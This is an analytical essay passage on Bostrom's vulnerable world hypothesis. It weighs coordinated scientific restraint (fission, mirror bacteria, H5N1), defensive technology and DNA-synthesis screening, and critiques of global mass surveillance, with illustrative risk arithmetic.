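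People who agree that a technology is dangerous still have to coordinate their response. Forethought's negotiation and verification tools could help, but its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that one group can often speed up a helpful tool by itself, whereas delaying a harmful one may need consensus. Forethought therefore concentrates on speeding up helpful tools, and thinks a gain of a few months could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the dangerous one it counters.

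Even this programme, which relies heavily on better reasoning, includes some surveillance. One of its proposed tools is AI monitoring to make sure that nobody is building extremely destructive weapons, designed to avoid the usual loss of privacy.

Forethought thinks AI could make collective reasoning either better or worse. AI could flood people with plausible errors, serve propagandists, or weaken the critical thinking of those who rely on it. It could also speed up events until nobody can follow them, even with the best tools. Forethought expects improvement or decline to reinforce itself, because people who reason well are better at recognising good tools and because new AI systems learn from what older ones wrote.

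AI advice may also come too late. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden wants AI to advise on what to do if destructive technology becomes cheap, but is unsure whether AI will be able to analyse such problems before it can cause them. There is some reason for pessimism, since AI has tended to improve fastest where people can check answers quickly, as in mathematics and programming. Nobody can quickly check a judgment that a line of research will be disastrous in 20 years, and a good forecasting record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that AI can make such judgments well.

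### A map that attackers could read

Ćirković illustrates what a complete map might look like with Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which communities use a database of all human technologies to keep out those they don't want. The heroine can look up any invention along with everything else it requires, a capability that would also help someone looking for an easy weapon.

A map that helps people avoid a black ball must also show attackers where to look. This is a serious problem, and Ćirković doesn't discuss it. AI makes it worse, because if a system can draw the map for a government, a similar system can draw it for anyone else who has access to one.

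Officials could keep the map secret, but they would then face Szilard's dilemma in the easy nukes story, where the government bans physics but can't explain why. The public couldn't examine the evidence, and researchers would have to take the ban on trust. A better compromise is a coarser map that could name a field to avoid but leave out the route, which protects people while the route is long and difficult.

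Sometimes openness is the safer choice. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on mirror-image bacteria, calls the threat avoidable "but only if we have common knowledge of it". Publicizing the danger makes sense because such bacteria are still very hard to make and hardly anybody would want to release them. A warning reaches many scientists who might have made them without knowing the danger, and few people who could make them to cause harm. A warning about a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery would be different, because almost every reader could build one.

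### One dissenter among many

Even if everybody had the same map, they would interpret it differently. That makes restraint vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, which in the earlier example made it 95 per cent likely that at least one of a hundred scientists would publish a dangerous fact.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show where such figures come from. Each of N people estimates the value of an action to the common good. The estimate equals the true value, V, plus a random error, and a person acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

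1 − F(−V)^N

If people's errors in judging an action follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, each person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for beneficial, and the odds that somebody in a group of four acts are about even. The 3 per cent chance of error for each of the hundred scientists corresponds to an action that is harmful by almost two standard deviations. Ninety-seven in a hundred people would recognise such an action as a mistake, but somebody in a group of a hundred would still almost certainly take it, even though nobody in the model is selfish or malicious.

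Better collective reasoning can greatly reduce the risk that someone takes a harmful action by mistake. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that each person should assume they are the most optimistic of everyone able to act, and demand stronger evidence before acting. They also suggest deferring to a majority vote, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". For example, consider five people who could each take an action whose harm equals one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. If each acts on their own judgment, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent. If they vote and accept the result, the chance that a majority wrongly favours the action is about 3 per cent.

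But the vote protects only to the extent that people abide by it. If 90 of the hundred scientists defer and ten do not, the chance that somebody proceeds is still 26 per cent. Discussion may also be impossible when people are afraid to spread the facts they would need to discuss. The curse can also work in reverse. When a treaty needs every country's signature, one country that misjudges it can block the agreement.

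Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that their principle looks doubtful when applied to history, because much of what people now call progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. The three philosophers answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that lone actors provided a useful correction.

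The historical objection is weaker when a single mistake with a technology could kill billions, since no number of useful leaks would make up for that. It still matters for whistleblowers, because a norm strong enough to restrain a reckless scientist could also stop a colleague from reporting them.

### Fission, gene splicing and bird flu

In 1939 Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep fission results out of the journals. Enrico Fermi agreed reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published measurements that spring which made a chain reaction look feasible. In 1940 American physicists arranged to withhold papers, including a measurement of how suitable graphite was for reactors. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Szilard's campaign came too late to hide the possibility of a chain reaction, but the secrecy in 1940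 may have helped slow the German nuclear program.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, also realised in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and shared the idea with other physicists, which Bostrom and colleagues say triggered Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. By then, the physicists who kept results from Germany were helping their own side build the weapon, and their secrecy was meant to win the race, no longer to keep the bomb from being invented.

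Biologists did better in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause was short, and the participants could expect to return to their experiments.

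By 2011, two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. A US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the teams' papers, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012. The board reversed its position in March after seeing revised manuscripts. Both papers appeared in full that year, and the researchers ended their pause in early 2013.

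Founding members of that board write in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that well-meaning, informed people often could not agree in such disputes, because weighing risks against benefits is partly a question of values. Better fact-checking would not have settled these disputes, and Forethought accepts that deep disagreements about values might remain even in its "more sensible world". The former board members propose requiring scientists to justify a dangerous experiment before they proceed by answering a set of questions, starting with whether it addresses a problem that humanity must solve to protect itself.

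### Mirror bacteria

An impressive recent case of foresight concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules can come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness. Because immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it.

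Scientists were enthusiastic about mirror life at first. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis thought that it would be unable to interact with other organisms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, found the prospect "inherently incredibly cool", as Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous. He began to take the risk seriously as their synthesis became possible, and raised his concerns with biosecurity experts at the funder Open Philanthropy.

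In December 2024, Adamala, Church and dozens of other scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report, arguing that nobody should create mirror life unless new evidence removed their concerns. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards it before deciding against it, and they believed no researcher was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides presenting their position, describes the practical benefits as limited, so they gave up relatively little by stopping.

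The warning left open how far to restrict related research. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed. Mirror-image molecules may be useful as medicines, and by September 2025 scientists were debating which steps towards a whole mirror-image cell to forbid.

Official bodies have responded fairly quickly. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*. The same paper quotes a note from an expert meeting that the British government convened: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". People learn about most technologies by trying them, but creating mirror life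 to learn its risks might itself cause a catastrophe.

Restraint over mirror life was holding in 2026 but was not yet secure. Glickstein (2026) wrote in November, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, that mirror life did not exist and that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years. The synthetic biologist John Glass says nearly everyone agrees that it is a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* notes that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria.

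In July, the research organisation RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which warns that some scientists may go ahead anyway because they reject the concerns, think they can control the risks, or hope for a controllable weapon. The first two motives are the optimistic misjudgments that drive the unilateralist's curse. The strategy rejects secrecy as infeasible and destabilizing. It urges the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. It also asks policymakers to pursue legislation and treaties.

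It also calls for monitoring and verification, which could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that 20 laboratories become able to make mirror bacteria and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 45 per cent. If a strong norm, backed by inspection, cuts each laboratory's yearly chance to 0.01 per cent, the 30-year chance falls to 6 per cent. Monitoring 20 laboratories is far easier than monitoring eight billion people, and it would be enough for as long as making mirror bacteria requires a well-equipped laboratory.

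## The case for protective technology and control of materials

Diseases evolve and laboratories have accidents, so some dangers will arise however careful scientists are. A society can prepare by limiting the damage from outbreaks and attacks, and by guarding the few supplies that attackers need. Supporters of this approach think it could provide much of the Panopticon's protection without surveillance of the public.

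### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his approach d/acc. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defence, decentralization and democracy, as well as for the "differential" in Bostrom's differential technological development. Like Bostrom, Buterin wants people to speed up protective technologies, but on the condition that these do not give more power to a central authority.

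He thinks the two aims support each other, because a society with better defences needs less enforcement. Switzerland could leave most decisions to its cantons and voters partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Similarly, the more secure computers are, the less the police need to intrude on people's privacy to catch each hacker, and the faster a country can make vaccines, the less it needs to pursue people who spread a disease.

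In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the freedom tag as an example of extreme central control. He mainly objects that central institutions are often the source of the danger. He points to virus research that several major governments funded and that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

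Buterin's optimism draws on smog and ozone depletion, problems that one generation of technology caused and the next, with deliberate effort, did much to fix. But those problems built up over decades, so people could study them while they worked on a remedy. With an agent like the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", there would be no second chance, so the defence would have to be in place before a release.

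He favours decentralized protection but accepts that there may not be time to build every defence. For AI, he would consider a central way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. He regards such controls as a stopgap because he expects that what needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

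### Immunity to pandemics

Carl Shulman, who writes the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, applied similar thinking to biology in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020). He argued that societies could eventually contain any new pandemic or biological weapon almost at once, using genetic sequencing cheap enough to look for unfamiliar organisms everywhere and physical barriers that keep germs out of buildings.

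Neither measure requires anyone to guess what an attacker will use. Research into specific threats can produce recipes for new ones, whereas an attacker can learn very little from a filter. Governments could also install both fully in advance, which would address Bostrom's worry that there may be only hours or days to respond. Nielsen points out that whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it meets, so the laws of physics alone don't determine how vulnerable the world is. This supports Shulman's hopes.

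Shulman's most ambitious barrier is a building that roughly meets the standard of a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest biosafety level. He put the cost of such laboratories at $700 to $1,200 per square foot, close to the price of an ordinary home in San Francisco. At $1,000 per square foot, giving everyone on Earth the 100 square feet that he estimates the average Indian has would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in total. That is about seven years of world output, whereas Bostrom's Panopticon would cost $140 per person per year.

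Shulman expects mass production to cut the price severalfold, but he doubts that countries would spend so much on a speculative threat unless AI and robotics had made them far richer. He guesses that some rich countries could do it today if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War. Until countries are far richer, protection has to come from cheaper measures.

### Clean air and early warning

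The simplest of these is better filtration and ventilation in ordinary buildings. Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, has paid for air filters, air-quality monitors and research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill airborne germs.

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that average starts at 3 and cleaner air prevents half of all infections, reducing it to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then take precautions that stop them from infecting anyone, it falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. For a much more contagious disease that starts at 12, the same measures reduce the average only to 2.4, and the outbreak keeps growing.

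Cleaning the air does not invade anyone's privacy, and it works equally well against a natural virus, a laboratory leak and an attack. It does little against diseases that spread by touch, food, water or insects, and indoor filters would not protect farmland or forests from mirror bacteria.

Outbreak monitoring means checking sewage, hospital samples or the air of public buildings for signs of disease. It gives people time to act but does not itself stop an outbreak. Shulman's example is the Italian town of Vò, where testing the whole population during the Covid-19 pandemic found 3 per cent infected. The figure fell to 0.3 per cent ten days later, and then to zero. Other places did far worse with testing and isolation, and Shulman acknowledges that early warning is useful only if health agencies investigate what they find.

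Sewage from a whole city reveals almost nothing about any one resident, but Shulman expects monitoring to reach individual buildings and eventually homes, where a positive result could identify a family. Buterin hopes that cryptography can keep people from being identified. In a scenario he sets in 2042, thousands of people share readings from their air testers through zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. A new pandemic fades within two months because 60 per cent of people wear masks when their testers beep and stay at home when they test positive. Buterin assumes this level of cooperation, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much the outcome depends on it and on how contagious the disease is.

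### Screening orders for DNA

The purpose of guarding materials is to stop an attacker before there is anything to contain, and nuclear weapons are the model for this approach. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, alarmed the writer John McPhee by explaining how little else someone with plutonium would need to make a crude bomb. Preventing such a bomb therefore depends on guarding the plutonium.

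The closest equivalent in biology is synthetic DNA. Laboratories order it from companies, which can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens before filling it. Scientists showed the need for this screening in 2002, when they made poliovirus chemically. Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

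In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, the trade magazine GEN reported in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

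The White House issued a national policy on 5 November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation, explains the rules in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* They take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must

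- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) through software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- check who the customer is;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that the verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and for up to five years.

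The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap for Bostrom's problem, because a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Protection against such a person depends on whether suppliers choose to screen all their customers. NTI wants Congress to require this screening, and bills are pending in both chambers.

Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids to screen orders and customers but does not require it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) compares American policy with efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

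### How well screening works

The software itself does fairly well. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) describes a test of four programs on fragments of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still calls for new approaches, since AI will keep getting better at disguising such proteins.

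A good program can also work from an incomplete list. The research consortium EBRC (2025) recommended defining a dangerous sequence by the hazard it poses, and no longer only by whether it comes from a listed organism.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports what three American researchers told *Science* about the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verified screening. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but worried about customers who divide an order among several suppliers, none of whom would see the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

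*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would get a dangerous order through 28 per cent of the time. In the earlier example of 80 attackers with a 5 per cent chance of success each, this would cut the chance of at least one success from 98 to 68 per cent, provided that all of them had to order DNA.

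If a refusal had no consequences, an attacker who tried five suppliers would get an order through 81 per cent of the time, so reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them. An attacker who knew which suppliers were careless would do even better. Sentinel Bio therefore wants to keep it uncertain which suppliers are careless, but this would also make it harder for the public to judge whether screening works.

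### Checking customers and laboratories

Customer checks can catch somebody who has no good reason to order a sequence, even if the software finds nothing wrong with it. They affect the privacy of biologists and the companies that employ them. Sotos counted 1.5 million people who have published articles on genetic techniques, which suggests that the checks would affect roughly one person in 5,000, whereas the Panopticon would monitor everybody.

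Vetting laboratories and their staff affects fewer people but intrudes more on their lives. In the United States, the FBI checks the background of everyone who seeks access to certain especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. These checks may keep out people with a record of violence, but they can miss a trusted insider such as Bruce Ivins.

Vetting also does little about accidents. Shulman found disturbingly frequent infections among workers in past biological weapons programmes. Few of these infections caused wider outbreaks, because the programmes mostly used diseases that could not cause pandemics. If a future illegal programme made a disease that could cause one, he thinks an accidental release might be a more likely threat than an attack.

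Rules for legitimate laboratories are also hard to write. Scientists gave mixed reviews to a 2026 American policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Nobody can enforce a standard consistently until people agree on what it means, and reaching that agreement requires collective reasoning.

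### Who pays for defence

Collective reasoning matters even more for deciding what to build and how to pay for it. Suppose an air filter costs a shop $1,000 a year. It saves the shop $300 in staff illness and saves everyone else $5,000, partly by keeping customers from infecting people who never enter the shop. The filter is worth more than five times its price, but the owner has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call such benefits public goods, and markets supply too few of them. Careful DNA suppliers have a similar problem, because they must compete with firms that skip the safeguards.

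Buterin writes that maximizing profit won't automatically lead people to the right technologies, but Nielsen objects that neither Buterin nor Bostrom solves the problem of aligning the market with protective technology. Nielsen doesn't want safety to depend on altruism alone. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they impose on others, perhaps with an "AI danger tax", but he thinks it is difficult to treat future harms like present ones.

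Nielsen was responding to Buterin's 2023 essay, and the 2025 essay offers a partial answer. One method Buterin has worked on is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, and a central pool pays whatever the donations don't cover. If one person gives $100, the project gets $100, but if a hundred people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. This rewards broad support, but critics complain that it becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but essential work gets nothing.

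Buterin's newer method, deep funding, asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. AI models then fill in the comparisons no juror made, and the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers sets the payments. He prefers narrow questions because people judge large ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

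This is a promising use of AI in collective reasoning, but protection against pandemics would be a hard test for it. Jurors can compare software projects that already exist, but would find it much harder to value a defence against a disease nobody has seen. The pool would also have to be enormous to pay for cleaner air in every school and office, so governments would probably have to supply most of the money.

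Governments have not been quick or generous so far. The United States took 24 years after the synthesis of poliovirus to mandate screening for some buyers, and NIST's new duties depend on funding that Endy thinks is uncertain. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats financing and governing a monitoring system as a separate subject.

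### Where the protection runs out

Bostrom supports most of these measures but expects them to work only against some black balls. They would help little in the easy nukes scenario, because everyone has the ingredients and no filter can stop a nuclear explosion.

Attackers may keep the advantage over defenders even in biology. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Shulman thinks the advantage could eventually shift to defenders, because barriers and detectors work without anyone having to understand each new pathogen. Both could be right about different periods. If so, there might be a dangerous period that begins when the weapons become easy to make and lasts until the barriers are in place.

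Controls on materials can help societies get through such a period, but they tend to weaken over time. Benchtop machines are moving DNA synthesis from a few companies to many laboratories, and Bostrom advises thinking twice before speeding up their development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* warns that regulators can't keep pace with rapidly falling technical barriers.

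Still, imperfect measures can add up. If screening left a 68 per cent chance of catastrophe and better defences contained nine in ten of the remaining releases, the chance would fall to 11 per cent. Some people who don't fear prison might also give up on an attack they expected to fail. But the calculation assumes the defences succeed or fail separately against each attacker. A pathogen that doesn't spread through the air would get past everybody's air filters at once, so a country would need several kinds of defence even if one looked excellent.

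## The case that a surveillance state is the greater danger

Even good air filters and careful DNA suppliers would not stop every attacker, and Bostrom's answer is to monitor everyone. His critics think the monitoring could do more harm than the weapons it is meant to guard against.

### Whether destruction is getting easier

When Bostrom first released his paper in November 2018, the economist Robin Hanson, a self-described big fan of Bostrom, raised objections on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Many people in the technology industry were warning then that guns, germs, computer hacking and other tools were letting smaller and smaller groups do more damage. Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

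Hanson also cited Kevin Kelly and Anders Sandberg. Kelly, a technology writer, claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg, who wrote about the unilateralist's curse with Bostrom, plotted an index of weapons' lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal.

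A bigger weakness is that a black ball doesn't have to follow a trend. In the easy nukes scenario, a graph of destructive power per person would have looked reassuring until the week Szilard thought of the chain reaction on his walk. But without a trend, the case for monitoring everybody depends on a weapon nobody has made yet.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme, unlikely scenarios favour more government and others favour less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom's argument weakens as the vulnerable world hypothesis becomes less probable, but the harms of a surveillance state would be the same even if the hypothesis were false.

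Suppose p is the chance that an easily weaponized technology devastates civilization if nobody builds the system, r is the share of that risk the system would remove, and t is the chance that the system itself leads to lasting global tyranny. If tyranny and devastation are equally bad, the system is worth building only if

p × r > t

With a 2 per cent chance of tyranny, a system that halves the risk of catastrophe, p, is worth building if p is above 4 per cent. If the system removes only a tenth of that risk, p must be above 20 per cent. Nobody knows any of these numbers, which is much of Hanson's point. He would prioritize improving how well governments govern, so that people could gain the benefits of stronger government with less of the harm.

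### The costs if everything goes well

Even if the system worked almost perfectly, honest officials ran it, and voters in every country had agreed to it, it would still have drawbacks. Bostrom himself lists several. People who believe everything they do is on the record may become "guarded and blandly conventional". Anonymity would no longer protect people with unpopular beliefs, so an intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life. He weighs these drawbacks against possible benefits, such as milder criminal penalties, more trust between strangers and fewer wars.

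The loss of privacy matters especially for collective reasoning. People usually try out new and unpopular ideas in private, on a friend or in a notebook, before defending them in public. A biologist who suspects that a colleague's respectable line of research leads to an easily weaponized technology would have to develop that suspicion while being watched. Surveillance would make people like that more timid in a society that relies on them to see danger coming.

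The High-tech Panopticon would record what people type and what they say at home. Street cameras record neither, so people may not adapt to the Panopticon as the British have mostly adapted to street cameras. The British might have objected even to the cameras if all of them had appeared at once.

A surveillance system could also leave a country less prepared for any attack it missed. If officials believed it stopped every attack, they would have less reason to pay for vaccines and air filters.

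### False alarms

A less reliable system would have most of these costs and fewer of the benefits. The most basic difficulty is that plotters are rare. On Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide. Even if all of them were plotting and the software flagged every one, wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of innocent people would add 8 million false alarms, or 1,000 for each plotter.

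| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom thinks a frightened public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To get the ratio that low, the software could wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of people.

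The table understates the false-alarm problem in two ways. First, it counts every undeterrable person as a plotter. If only 80 of them have the means to attack, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would flag 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, and getting back to a hundred would take a rate of one in a million. Second, it covers a single check, whereas the Panopticon would check people all the time. At a rate of 0.01 per cent a day, it would flag about 290 million people at least once in a year if errors were random. In practice the number would probably be lower, because the same people, such as hobby chemists, would set it off repeatedly.

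A second check would help. If human reviewers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people among the 8 million, only 80,000 would remain, or ten for each plotter. But if the reviewers also cleared one plotter in ten by mistake, 800 plotters would go free. The earlier example required stopping 399 of every 400, which would let only 20 escape. Designers of a detector have to trade false alarms against missed plotters. They would also have almost no real cases to learn from, because nobody has yet plotted with a weapon of this kind.

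The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In Bostrom's design, a freedom officer may begin by asking the wearer to explain. At 8 million false alarms a day, an average person would get such a call about once every three years. Many people might put up with that to prevent a plague. If being flagged meant prison, or even losing a job in a laboratory, the same error rate would be intolerable.

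### The record of bulk surveillance

Governments have already tried collecting data on whole populations to catch terrorists. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study threats to humanity's survival, Cremer and Kemp (2024) write that there is little to no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

The best-known official review supports critics of mass surveillance. For years the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including numbers and times but not the content of the calls. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme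 had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the board thought the FBI might have found anyway. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

Other programmes did better. In July 2014 the same board found that another NSA programme, which collects the communications of foreigners abroad, had helped uncover previously unknown plots. But the board stressed that this programme selects particular targets and does not collect in bulk, so its success supports watching suspects more than watching everybody. In Britain, David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined four bulk powers in 2016. He found a proven operational case for three, and a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, which allows the intelligence agencies to hack equipment on a large scale.

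These results are only a partial guide to catastrophic plots. The failure of the telephone programme doesn't show that the Panopticon would fail, because a freedom tag could detect somebody working alone at a kitchen table and call records can't. The stakes also differ, and Bostrom notes that even the attacks of 11 September 2001 were insignificant by the standards of his paper. A programme that stopped one ordinary bombing in 20 years would be hard to justify, but one that stopped a single release of the agent in "moderately easy bio-doom" would have saved billions of lives.

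A surveillance tool can be useful against ordinary terrorism even if it helps with only a few investigations a year, because police catch other plots by other means and a country survives the ones they miss. Bostrom's argument requires near-perfect interception, and none of these reviews reported anything close to that.

### Who would control it

If the surveillance system blocked every other route to mass destruction, anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a strong reason to seek a job inside it. The people at the top could do even more damage. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million of the country's roughly 8 million people. This was around a fifth to a quarter of the population, a larger share than the 15 per cent of humanity in Bostrom's threshold for devastation. A Vietnamese invasion ended their rule, but a world government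 would have no neighbour to overthrow it. Bostrom acknowledges that if a bad enough ideology captured it, political progress might end for good.

He considers this danger in a note. A centralised AI police force could crush any resistance and robots could replace workers, which would remove two practical reasons for rulers not to kill their own people. He is somewhat reassured that rulers with such a police force could keep power without mass killing, and that automation would make them rich anyway. This reassurance applies to rulers who kill for power or wealth, but the Khmer Rouge killed largely for ideology.

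Well-meaning rulers would face bad incentives too. A government can prevent catastrophes only while it stays in power, so it could come to treat its opponents as a threat to humanity. It would also have reason to block harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals, and to develop dangerous weapons itself to stay ahead. And a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to an arms race "becomes trivial", since the authority simply prohibits it. But many governments that could end wasteful farm subsidies keep paying them because farmers are well organised.

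Cremer and Kemp add that the worst hazards often come from those who control surveillance: powerful states, large technology firms and the arms industry. A system that watched the public would leave them largely unwatched. This objection is strong where the danger comes from governments, but weaker for an easily weaponized technology, which by definition is dangerous in the hands of ordinary people, although a powerful laboratory might still invent it.

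They call governments' tendency to meet threats by asserting their authority the "Stomp Reflex". Their best historical example is nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war justified letting one person, the American president, order a nuclear attack, and it led to much more official secrecy. They doubt the secrecy did much to stop the spread of the bomb, but think it weakened democratic control of the military. They also cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after controlling for the disasters' severity. This is only a correlation, and governments may use more of these powers where the response is already going badly.

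### The Ye Wenjie effect

Surveillance could also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. Ćirković calls one version of this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She is later sent to work at a secret military radio base, where she receives a message from aliens warning humans not to answer. By then she despises humanity, so she answers and invites the aliens to invade.

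Ćirković hypothesizes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, through both the cruelty of totalitarian governments and the appeal of totalitarian ideas, which lead some people to revel in destruction and others to lose all sympathy for humanity. He fears a vicious circle in which monitoring gradually becomes oppressive, the oppression creates more would-be destroyers, and the state responds with more monitoring.

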